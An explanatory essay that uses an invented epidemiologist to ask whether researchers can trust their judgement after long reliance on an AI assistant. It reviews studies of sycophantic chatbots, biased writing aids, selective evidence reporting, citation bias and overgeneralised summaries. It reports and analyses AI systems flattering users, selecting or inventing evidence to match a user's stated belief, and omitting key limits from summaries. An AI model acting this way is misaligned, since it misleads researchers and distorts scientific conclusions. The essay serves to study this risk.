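# Can a scientist trust her own judgement once an AI may have shaped her research and beliefs?

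## What situation is the scientist in, and why is it a dilemma?

Many scientists now do part of their research with a conversational AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that can search for papers, suggest ideas, write code and draft text. These systems make mistakes, and some of the mistakes are biased in a particular direction. A researcher who has worked with an assistant for a long time may therefore hold beliefs that she would not hold without it. Steering here means any effect of the assistant on what a researcher asks, sees or believes that does not depend on what is true, whether or not anyone intended it. Once she learns that steering may have happened, she has to work out how far she can trust her own judgement, and she has to use that judgement to do it. Philosophers discuss the general problem as epistemic self-doubt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic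 Self-Doubt* defines as doubt about one's own ability to reach a good epistemic state, such as having true beliefs.

The scientist in this example is an invented epidemiologist who studies whether a common drug lowers the risk of a disease. She suspected from the start that it does. For eighteen months she used a single AI assistant to search the literature, choose hypotheses, write her analysis code and draft her papers. She is now 90% confident that the drug lowers the risk. Then the company that provides the assistant tells its users that it may have favoured whatever they already suspected. The company cannot say which of her conversations were affected, if any.

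Nothing in that message is about the drug. Her confidence may be justified because she asked good questions and got good answers, or she may have spent eighteen months getting the AI to agree with her.

### How ordinary is her case?

The scientist's situation is fairly ordinary. The publisher Wiley surveyed more than 2,400 researchers and found that use of AI for research and publication tasks rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while use of AI tools of any kind rose from 57% to 84%, according to Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”*. The tasks she uses AI for are also common. In Elsevier's *Researcher of the Future* (2025), a survey of more than 3,000 researchers, 61% used AI tools to find and summarize recent research, 51% to do literature reviews, 38% to analyse data and 38% to draft papers or reports.

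That leaves the choice of hypotheses, where one might expect scientists to keep the work for themselves. Many don't. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. A summary page, OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, gives 68% as the share who used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. When these scientists were looking for a direction, they often asked the system to propose one. When they were developing a specific question, they typically brought the idea themselves and asked the system to refine or evaluate it, which is just where a system that favours its users' suspicions would do the most harm. On average they followed up on the output, to clarify, check or revise it, after about a third of their requests. (They may of course have checked more of it outside the chat.)

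All three of these researchers work for OpenAI or under contract to it, and the study has other weaknesses. The Chinese science reporter 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, notes that it has not been peer reviewed, that the participants were already interested in using AI, and that a tool sorted the messages, so no human could verify the sorting.

Estimates of how often scientists use AI vary. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, surveyed over 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026) and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO* (Nature, 2026) reports a poll of 1,907 scientists in which 25% said they use AI daily, 26% weekly and 34% never. Nature's respondents chose to answer a poll on its website, on social media or in its newsletter, and nearly half of them felt negative about AI, so neither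 survey's figure should be taken as the true rate. Still, about half of Nature's respondents use AI at least weekly, although 63% think the risks of using tools such as language models to analyse data and literature outweigh the benefits, so knowing about the risks evidently does not stop people from using AI.

In the survey behind Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), around 48% of researchers with under three years' experience reported frequently using AI to gather information and to improve or edit papers, compared with around 34% of those with twenty years or more. If a scientist in the less experienced group has worked with an assistant for eighteen months, that is at least half her career, and she has little earlier work of her own to compare with what she has done since.

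These percentages cover each task separately, so they do not show how many people hand all four to one assistant for a year and a half. The epidemiologist may use AI more heavily than most, but each of the four tasks is one that a large share of her colleagues also give to AI.

### What the assistant may have shaped

The obvious place to look for damage is in the text, code and figures that the assistant made and the scientist kept. For example, the analysis code might drop every patient who stopped taking the drug within three months. If people who feel ill are the most likely to stop, the remaining patients will be healthier than the full group, and the drug will seem more effective than it is. That would be a serious flaw, but a competent programmer who knows the field can find the line of code that causes it.

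The assistant may also have influenced which questions she asked, which sources she read and which methods she used. It may have listed forty supportive papers ahead of five that found nothing, or offered her several definitions of the disease that all suited the hunch. Even if every paper is real and every line of code is correct, the research could still be missing something important. For example, doctors may prescribe the drug mostly to patients who are healthier to begin with, which alone could produce her result. If neither she nor the assistant ever raised that possibility, nothing in her files will show that it was overlooked.

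The AI may also have changed her judgement, meaning what seems plausible, important or settled to her. After eighteen months she may find one biological mechanism obvious and a rival explanation hardly worth investigating. *Who Do You Trust More* (Hong and Drew, 2026) argues that researchers easily mistake an assistant's fluent, confident answers for authoritative ones, and that responsibility for judgement calls then shifts gradually from the person to the machine. The paper has no measurements of its own, so experiments on belief change are a better test of this claim. If the paper is right, though, this kind of damage is worse than the others, because she would also use her judgement to inspect the code and notice the missing papers.

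### Where steering comes from

The most ordinary way an AI could distort her research is by making mistakes. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student who works on clinical prediction models, told Nature that using a language model to extract data from PDF articles made his project feasible, but that the model made mistakes. Noble (2026), in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, traces the errors of AI models to the limits of their training data and to how the model fits that data. Such errors need not favour any conclusion, so one might hope that they would cancel out over eighteen months.

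They may not, because, as Noble also points out, the inner workings of these models are opaque, which makes it easier for a researcher to accept a wrong conclusion when it matches her hypothesis. Suppose the assistant's mistakes are evenly split between favouring the drug and counting against it. The epidemiologist tracks down the ones that count against it, because those results surprise her, and misses the ones that favour it. The results she keeps then lean towards her hunch, even though the assistant's output did not.

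Bias from training is different because it tends to push everyone the same way. A model learns from what people have written, so if more published reports describe drugs that worked than drugs that did nothing, the model's answers may well have the same bias. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity whom 许 quotes, sees a related danger that using AI to come up with ideas will crowd research around the same popular topics.

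The provider's message describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The direction of this bias depends on who is asking. A rival who suspected that the drug was useless could have spent the same eighteen months with the same assistant and become more convinced of that. Finally, a person or organisation that controls an assistant could deliberately slant its answers towards a conclusion that suits them.

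If a search leaves out an important paper, the epidemiologist cannot tell from that one answer whether the cause was a glitch, a skew in the training data, her own phrasing of the question or somebody's interest in the result.

### The terms she needs

In epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, a person's credence in a claim is her degree of confidence in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scientist's credence that the drug lowers the risk is 0.9, which means she thinks the claim is nine times as likely to be true as false.

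Her first-order evidence is whatever bears directly on that claim, such as trial data on the drug. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well she has gathered or weighed the first-order evidence. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) illustrates the difference with weather forecasts. An updated forecast may give me a reason to expect less sun tomorrow without implying that my earlier thinking was at fault. If I learn that my predictions have been systematically too sunny, I may also have to expect less sun, but because of evidence about me. The provider's message gives the epidemiologist this second kind of evidence, whereas a new trial would be like the updated forecast.

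A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief one already holds. A large, careful trial that found no benefit would be a defeater for her belief, because it would count against the claim itself. The provider's message could also be a defeater, because it may give her a reason to think that her evidence supports the claim less well than she supposed, even though it gives her no reason to think that the drug fails.

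Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often she is right at that confidence. If the epidemiologist gave a credence of 0.9 to a hundred claims and only sixty turned out to be true, she would be badly calibrated at that level. Psychologists find that highly confident people tend on average to be overconfident, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives eyewitnesses as an example. A sycophantic assistant could make this worse by raising her confidence without making her right more often. She probably doesn't have a hundred settled claims to check, because questions about drugs and diseases can take years to resolve and she has had the assistant for a year and a half.

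### The two horns

Suppose she relies on her judgement. She spends a week rereading the papers and going through the code, and the case for the drug seems strong to her. But if the assistant has shifted her sense of what a strong case looks like, the case would seem strong even if it were weak, so she has learned little from her review about whether that shift happened.

Feeling clear-headed does not help the scientist tell whether her judgement is sound. Christensen imagines an experiment with a substance that impairs people's ability to solve simple logic puzzles. Four in five people are susceptible, and they almost always get the answers wrong while feeling normal. Suppose someone solves a puzzle with great confidence, then hears that the substance was in her coffee. She cannot reassure herself by noting how obvious her answer looks, because the people affected also find their answers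 obvious.

The epidemiologist also cannot use her conclusion as evidence that her judgement is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel, then notices that she is flying high enough for thin air to impair her reasoning. She might argue that the instruments support her answer, that she reached that answer, and that the thin air must therefore not affect her. Most people will see that this argument fails. The epidemiologist would make the same mistake if she argued that the drug plainly works, that she concluded it does, and that the assistant must therefore have left her judgement alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that a reason to think a source unreliable defeats the justification for every belief that rests on it, and that circular arguments cannot restore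 that justification.

Suppose she sets her judgement aside and relies on some other check. She could rerun the code, put the question to a different assistant, ask a colleague or analyse a new group of patients. These would catch different mistakes, and somebody has to decide which mistakes are worth catching. Say she picks the new patients, and the drug's users turn out to have a 5% lower risk, with a margin of error from 15% lower to 6% higher. That could be a failure to confirm her result or a weak confirmation of a smaller effect. If she asks two experts and they disagree, she has to decide whom to believe, and she can only do that with the judgement she set aside.

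Her doubt also depends on her judgement, because she had to read the provider's message, take it as genuine and see that it applied to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is told that he has unknowingly swallowed a hallucinogen. He can reasonably ignore the warning if it comes from a smirking, known practical joker, but not if it comes from a trusted friend. Deciding which warnings to take seriously requires judgement, so a scientist who had given hers up would have no grounds for heeding the provider's message.

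The epidemiologist's situation is harder to get out of than the everyday cases in which people have reason to doubt their judgement. Christensen also describes a medical resident who prescribes a treatment and then hears from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He lowers his confidence and rechecks his thinking. He doesn't face a dilemma, because he knows what is wrong with him, knows that sleep will fix it, and has a long record of rested decisions to go back to. He also has no reason to think that tiredness has changed his idea of a good recheck. The epidemiologist has no date by which she can expect the assistant's effect to wear off, and the assistant may also have changed her idea of a good recheck.

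How serious the dilemma is therefore depends on how far the steering went. If it stopped at the product, she can go through the files with sound judgement, and her position is close to the resident's. If it reached the inquiry, her judgement is still sound, but the information she had was selected, and she needs to find out what was left out. She faces the full dilemma only if the steering reached her judgement, and she can't tell from the provider's message whether it did.

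## How can an assistant change what she believes without her noticing?

The epidemiologist faces the full dilemma only if the assistant changed her judgement, so she needs to know how easily that happens and whether she would have noticed. Experiments with several thousand people show that a few minutes with an AI can shift people's opinions or make them overconfident. When researchers asked afterwards, most of those whose opinions had shifted were unaware of the influence. The participants were mostly members of the public doing short tasks, so it is less certain how far the results apply to a trained scientist with eighteen months of work behind her.

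### Writing with a biased assistant

The epidemiologist let her assistant draft her papers, and there is good evidence that writing with an AI can change the writer's opinions. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) reported two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on social issues, some with an AI that the researchers had set up to suggest sentence endings favouring one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the AI offered to complete the sentence by arguing that it should be illegal because it violates the US constitution.

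Participants then rated their own position from 1 to 5. People who had used the biased AI ended up almost half a point closer to its side than people who had not. That difference, about an eighth of the scale's range, would not turn a firm opponent into a supporter, but it is large for a few lines of autocomplete. Roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help still called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

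Part of the effect seems to come from writing. When the researchers showed people the same suggestions as ordinary text, the suggestions had less influence, perhaps because someone who puts an argument into her own essay starts to think of it as hers. But attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. So even if the epidemiologist deleted every sentence she disagreed with, reading those sentences could still have affected her.

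Warning participants that the AI was biased did not help either. Their attitudes still shifted, whether the researchers told them beforehand or afterwards. The provider's message to the epidemiologist is also a warning that came afterwards. If she is like these participants, reading it will not by itself move her beliefs back to where they would have been.

An earlier experiment, described in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), supports this finding. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say they held the opinion it favoured. However, both studies come from overlapping teams at Cornell University and concern social questions on which people can reasonably differ. A belief about a drug may be harder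 to shift, because data can contradict it. The 2026 experiments also measured attitudes in a survey after the task, so they do not show how long such a shift lasts.

### Being agreed with

The autocomplete tool pushed everyone towards a side that the researchers had chosen. The epidemiologist's assistant may instead have pushed her further in the direction she was already going. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common this behaviour is and what it does to people. They gave 11 AI models 11,587 questions and statements about what users had done or planned to do, and the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. Two thousand of these came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and in each of them the other forum members had decided that the person was.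 The models took the person's side in 51% of them. (The models included GPT-4o and some from the Llama 3 family, which are old by now, so current assistants may have different rates.)

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic AI and others to one that did not endorse what they had done. The first group rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right, and they were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. Many participants described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

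Distrusting AI may not protect people from its influence. In another of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but the reply affected their judgement just as much.

The study compared an AI that approved with one that disapproved, but included no neutral AI, so some of the difference between the two groups may exist because the disapproving AI made people doubt themselves. The findings also may not fully apply to the epidemiologist, because the participants were judging quarrels and, unlike her, had no trials to consult.

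In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved short puzzles that have right answers but invite a quick, wrong one. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten.

In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer on some puzzles and a tempting wrong one on the rest. They solved 71.0% when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about four times in five. People with access to the chatbot were still more confident overall (77%) than those who worked alone (65%),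 and receiving more wrong answers did not significantly lower their confidence.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender: adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They accept that deferring to a system that is usually right can be sensible, and the participants had no particular reason to expect a chatbot to be wrong half the time. But the participants could have checked its answers, since every puzzle could be solved with a little thought, and most of those who asked the chatbot did not catch its mistakes.

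Encouragingly, participants in the third experiment rejected wrong advice more often when they earned money for correct answers and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. The rate rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The epidemiologist has at least as much reason to want correct answers, because her reputation depends on them, but nobody tells her after each literature search whether the assistant's summary was right.

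### A puzzle that resembles research

Research is more like guessing a rule from examples than solving a set puzzle. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how an AI affects that kind of reasoning. They adapted a classic psychology task in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "each number goes up by two". In this version, the rule was just that all three numbers are even.

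The 557 participants did this with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The AI then supplied the next sequence. If someone guessed "goes up by two", a confirming AI might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. A disconfirming AI might offer 2-8-14, which fits the real rule and shows that the guess is wrong.

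| How the AI behaved | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chose sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | up 9.5 points |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | up 5.4 points |
| Chose sequences that broke the guess | 14.1% | down 20.6 points |
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | down 56.8 points |

A fifth group had an AI that praised their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

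The second row is the most worrying because nobody had told that chatbot to flatter anyone. Its users found the rule about as rarely as users of the chatbot told to confirm every guess, while people who saw random sequences found it five times as often. More people dropped out of the random group, but the gap would still be wide if all the dropouts had failed. The smaller difference between the confirming and disconfirming AI could be due to chance.

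Batista and Griffiths explain the result with probability theory. Suppose a researcher has evidence d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a credence p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, with probability equal to her credence in it, and tells the AI about it. An unbiased AI would then give her an example from the real world, but a sycophantic one gives her an example, d₁, of the kind she should expect if h* were true. She doesn't know this, so she updates as usual, and her new credence in each hypothesis is proportional to p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀).

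When an AI chooses examples to fit the hypothesis a researcher mentions, the examples cannot teach her anything new about the world, because the AI chose them on the basis of what she already believed. Across all the hypotheses she might have mentioned, the examples have the same spread she would have predicted, so on average her credences stay exactly where they started. But each researcher mentions a particular hypothesis and keeps getting examples that fit it, so she becomes more and more sure of it.

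If a hundred epidemiologists each have a credence of 0.6 that a drug works, sixty of them might tell a fully sycophantic assistant that it works, and forty that it doesn't. If they keep talking to the assistant for long enough, the sixty will become almost certain that the drug works and the forty almost certain that it doesn't. The group's average credence will still be 0.6, whether or not the drug works. This can happen even if they are all diligent and have no preferred answer, as long as they assume that the assistant's examples are a fair sample.

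The task took most people about five minutes, and little depended on the result. Participants also couldn't test sequences of their own, whereas a scientist can design a study that might prove her wrong. The epidemiologist could have done that at any point, although she would probably have asked the assistant to help her choose the study.

### Could a perfect reasoner avoid it?

Perhaps the participants in these experiments could have escaped with more care or a better understanding of sycophancy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea in a simulation. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary reasoner who always changes her credence by exactly the amount that the evidence calls for, given what she believes about where the evidence came from. The model applies to any claim that is either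 true or false. Suppose that the claim is "the drug works" and that it is in fact false. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. She chooses it in proportion to her credence, so if she is 70% confident that the drug works, she says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately receives two new pieces of evidence. Each one has a three in five chance of pointing towards the truth and a two in five chance of pointing away from it.
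3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. It may choose at random and report honestly, or it may be sycophantic and report whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to make that up. The probability that it is sycophantic is called π (pi).
4. The user updates her credence and the next round begins.

At first the user assumes that the chatbot is always honest. A supportive report is 1.5 times as likely if the drug works than if it doesn't, so each one multiplies her odds that it works by 1.5. A single supportive report takes her from 50% to 60%. Once supportive reports outnumber unsupportive ones by twelve, she is over 99% confident. The process feeds itself because the more she believes the false claim, the more often she states it, and the more often a sycophantic chatbot backs her up.

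Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven rates of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an honest chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten caused significantly more of these failures than an honest one. To test whether invented evidence alone explained the failures, they also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled users less often than the sycophantic one.

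They then tested two remedies. The first was a chatbot that could report only true evidence but could choose which evidence to report. It did less damage, but it still misled people more often than an honest chatbot. In the model, when the drug does nothing, only 40% of the evidence suggests that it works. But the chatbot has two pieces to choose from, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them supports a user who thinks the drug works. Most of the evidence she hears therefore favours a useless drug, even though all of it is true.

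The second remedy was to tell the user about sycophancy. This user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic, and she uses each reply to learn about both the drug and the chatbot. She did much better, but was still misled significantly more often than with an honest chatbot whenever π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range she was misled less often, because she soon detects a chatbot that agrees with everything. A moderately sycophantic one is harder to detect, since an honest chatbot would also agree with her most of the time if she were right.

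When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, some of the effect remained. The informed user was worse off with a chatbot that selected true evidence than with one that made evidence up. They suggest selection leaves fewer statistical traces for her to detect.

Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal reasoner in their simulation as an upper limit on how well real people can resist an assistant's influence. I think that claim is too strong.

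The simulated user gets all her evidence from the chatbot, while the epidemiologist also reads papers she found herself and talks to colleagues. Real people can also be stubborn, which sometimes protects them. The simulation still shows that careful reasoning and a general warning are not enough on their own. It also matches some real cases. Chandra and colleagues mention Allan Brooks, who came to believe through long conversations with a chatbot that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. He eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to believe in his discovery.

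### Does expertise protect her?

In *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, Requarth (2026) argues that an expert can often tell when a particular suggestion is wrong, but that noticing a change in how she sees the whole problem is a separate skill, which expertise may not provide. A senior neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on her grant proposals told him she wasn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active". The epidemiologist might likewise trust her scientific training to help her recognise a bad argument.

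For example, the assistant might suggest that the epidemiologist compare high and low doses of the drug, and propose a flawed way to do it. She spots the flaw and designs a better comparison. She has rejected the assistant's method, but she is now spending the month on doses and may never ask whether the people who take the drug were healthier to begin with.

Requarth's evidence comes mostly from research on anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls her own estimate towards it. In one experiment, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll influenced their choice. In another, estate agents and students saw property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely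 denied it and credited their professional judgement.

The estate agents are the better comparison for the epidemiologist, because their experience did not make them less biased and seems to have made them worse at noticing the bias. But neither experiment involved AI, and a single number influences someone in a much simpler way than eighteen months of conversation. Requarth also cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. This study is closer to her situation, but six people is a very small sample.

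Knowing a lot about AI may not help either. Requarth describes a 2025 study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the law-school admission test. Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident in their performance but less accurate in judging it. He concludes that knowledge about AI made their self-assessment worse, but this comparison can't establish that. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in other ways, and they may have been overconfident before they learned about it.

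Requarth concedes that science may attract people who are unusually resistant to influence, and some of Shaw and Nave's results are consistent with this. In their first experiment, people who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who enjoy effortful thinking did better on the puzzles where it was wrong. Scientists probably score above average on both. But the puzzles only tested whether people could reject a wrong answer, which Requarth accepts that experts can do, not whether they would notice that they had started asking different questions.

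The most useful evidence would come from following scientists who use AI in their own field and looking for changes in their thinking that they had missed. Requarth wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet done this. He would bet that scientists are not completely immune, and he thinks anyone who claims to be an exception should have to prove it. That seems fair for the epidemiologist. Her only evidence is that she doesn't feel influenced, and most participants in the autocomplete experiments didn't feel influenced either.

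### Her judgement without the assistant

Some experiments suggest that an assistant can keep affecting someone's judgement after she stops using it, so the epidemiologist may not be able to look at her evidence afresh just by closing the chat window. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), people looked at groups of twelve faces and decided whether they were more sad or more happy overall. Participants had a slight bias at first, which disappeared with practice. In 300 more rounds, they gave an answer, saw a biased AI's answer and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with it increased their own bias.

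*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants classified images of invented tissue samples with help from a supposed AI that made systematic errors, then did the same task without it. The researchers concluded that participants kept making the AI's errors on their own. This is a small-scale version of what the epidemiologist fears, although the participants, unlike her, had no training in the task and so had no earlier habits to fall back on.

 

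She could also have lost skills without picking up any false beliefs. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on doctors who use AI during endoscopy, which examines the inside of the body with a camera. Doctors who repeatedly defer to the AI's recommendations can become worse at diagnosis without it. The size of any loss could be quite different for a scientist, because judging a body of research is a different skill from spotting something abnormal on a screen, and scientists get far less practice at it than doctors get at reading the screen.

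The epidemiologist has written hardly any analysis code herself for eighteen months, and the assistant has done most of her searching. Even if her opinions about the drug are sound, she may be slower to spot a faulty line of code or a missing group of studies than she used to be. She never measured either skill before she started using the assistant, so she has no baseline for comparison.

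## How can an assistant steer her research even if everything it says is true?

In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that reported only true evidence could still mislead its user by choosing which evidence to report. The epidemiologist's assistant could have been selective in the same way when it found her papers, proposed hypotheses and decided which analysis to run first. She could confirm that every paper exists and every number is right, and still be far too confident.

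### Eight studies out of twenty

Suppose twenty equally good studies of the drug exist. Each has a 0.6 probability of supporting the drug if it works, and a 0.4 probability if it doesn't. The epidemiologist asks for the evidence, and the assistant shows her eight real studies, all supportive, and describes them correctly.

How far the eight supportive studies should move her depends on how the assistant chose them. If it picked eight studies at random and all of them supported the drug, each result is 1.5 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't (0.6 divided by 0.4). Together, they favour the drug by 1.5 to the 8th power, or about 26 to 1. If she started at 50%, she should now be 96% confident that the drug works.

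If the assistant always shows supportive studies first, she learns from the same eight studies only that at least eight of the twenty are supportive. Even a useless drug would have eight supportive studies out of twenty on average. The probability of at least eight is about 0.98 if the drug works and 0.58 if it doesn't, so the evidence favours the drug by only 1.7 to 1, and she should raise her confidence that it works from 50% to 63%.

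She therefore has to condition on how the assistant chose the evidence, which means asking how likely she was to see these eight studies given the way it picks them. She may reply that she doesn't know how it picks them. But a slight suspicion is enough to change the answer a lot:

| What she believed beforehand about the assistant's choice | How strongly the eight studies favour the drug | Her confidence, starting from 50% |
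|---|---|---|
| Certainly random | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| 1% chance that it shows supportive studies first, otherwise random | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10% chance that it shows supportive studies first, otherwise random | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| Certainly shows supportive studies first | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |

The numbers fall so fast because a random sample would produce eight supportive studies in a row less than 2% of the time, even if the drug works. An assistant that puts supportive studies first would produce eight in a row most of the time, so the streak is mainly evidence about the assistant.

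Asking for one more study could help her a lot. If the assistant puts supportive studies first and the ninth one found no benefit, she knows that exactly eight of the twenty are supportive, which is evidence against the drug by about 5 to 1. Some kinds of selection are harmless, though. If the assistant had listed the studies alphabetically by author, the first eight would be as good as a random sample, because an author's surname has nothing to do with whether the drug works.

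### Oracles, Quants and three illusions

Much of the current debate about how AI might narrow what scientists see goes back to *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. In it, Messeri and Crockett (2024) examined how scientists were proposing to use AI and found four roles. An Oracle searches and summarises the literature and suggests hypotheses. A Surrogate generates data that would be hard to collect, for example by answering questions in place of human participants. A Quant analyses data too large or complex for people to handle. An Arbiter judges the merit of papers and grant proposals or predicts which findings will replicate. The epidemiologist used her assistant as an Oracle and a Quant.

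Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who trust AI in these roles may believe they understand more than they do. A scientist with an illusion of explanatory depth thinks she understands a phenomenon more deeply than she does, perhaps because she has a model that predicts it well. One with an illusion of exploratory breadth thinks she is considering every testable hypothesis when she is considering only those that AI tools are good at testing. One with an illusion of objectivity thinks the AI has no point of view, or that it represents everyone's, when in fact it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

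The epidemiologist should probably worry most about the illusion of exploratory breadth, which is believing she has explored more widely than she has. If she mistakes the eight studies for the whole literature, she has a similar illusion about the evidence.

The article was mostly a prediction. It cites experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, including some in which people overestimated their own knowledge after looking up explanations online, but it relies more on argument for the other two illusions. In Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a public discussion, Messeri said that she and Crockett had expected to wait about five years to see whether they were on the right track, but after two she thought there was already "ample empirical evidence" for some of the changes they had imagined. That evidence is better for some of the epidemiologist's tasks than for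 others.

### Which papers she sees

AI models tend to recommend famous papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references that ten models gave in four fields. The real references had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields themselves. Between 77% and 92% of the references were free to read. The two models that invented the most references had the weakest preference for famous papers, so an assistant that makes fewer mistakes may favour them more.

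Human authors also prefer well-known papers, so comparing the models with the median paper exaggerates how much they differ from a colleague. Comparing them with the papers scientists cite would be fairer. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models wrote reference lists. The models strongly favoured recent and highly cited papers, short titles and prestigious journals. But biases by gender, ethnicity and country were weaker than in real citations. An assistant that searches a live database may have different preferences.

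If trials that found a benefit are cited more often than trials that found none, an assistant that favours highly cited papers will tend to show the ones that support the drug first. This could happen even if the assistant had no preference for supportive papers and took no account of what the epidemiologist suspected.

An assistant also selects what to report from each paper, because a summary has to leave things out. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim: dropping the limits on whom it covers, changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

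One of the abstracts reported that, at two particular weekly doses, the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and did not affect their body mass index. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for improving blood sugar control in these patients. Nothing in that summary is obviously false, but it omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the body mass index result.

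Three of the newer models, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with simply asking for a summary.

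These results may not apply to the epidemiologist's assistant. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts, and the newest models in the study date from early 2025. Changing the tense is also a fairly minor error, and more than half of the 200 abstracts already contained a broad claim of one of these kinds. However, the details that summaries drop are often the ones she needs. If a trial found a benefit only in patients under 60, and the summary reports only that the drug lowered the risk, she will count it as support for a wider claim than the trial tested.

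### Which questions she asks

The evidence that AI narrows scientists' questions is weaker, although one very large study is often cited for it. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in Nature in 2026, examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, dating from 1980 to 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75%.

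Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. But samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, measured by how widely the papers spread out in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. Papers that built on the same AI study were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were working on the same problem without taking much notice of one another.

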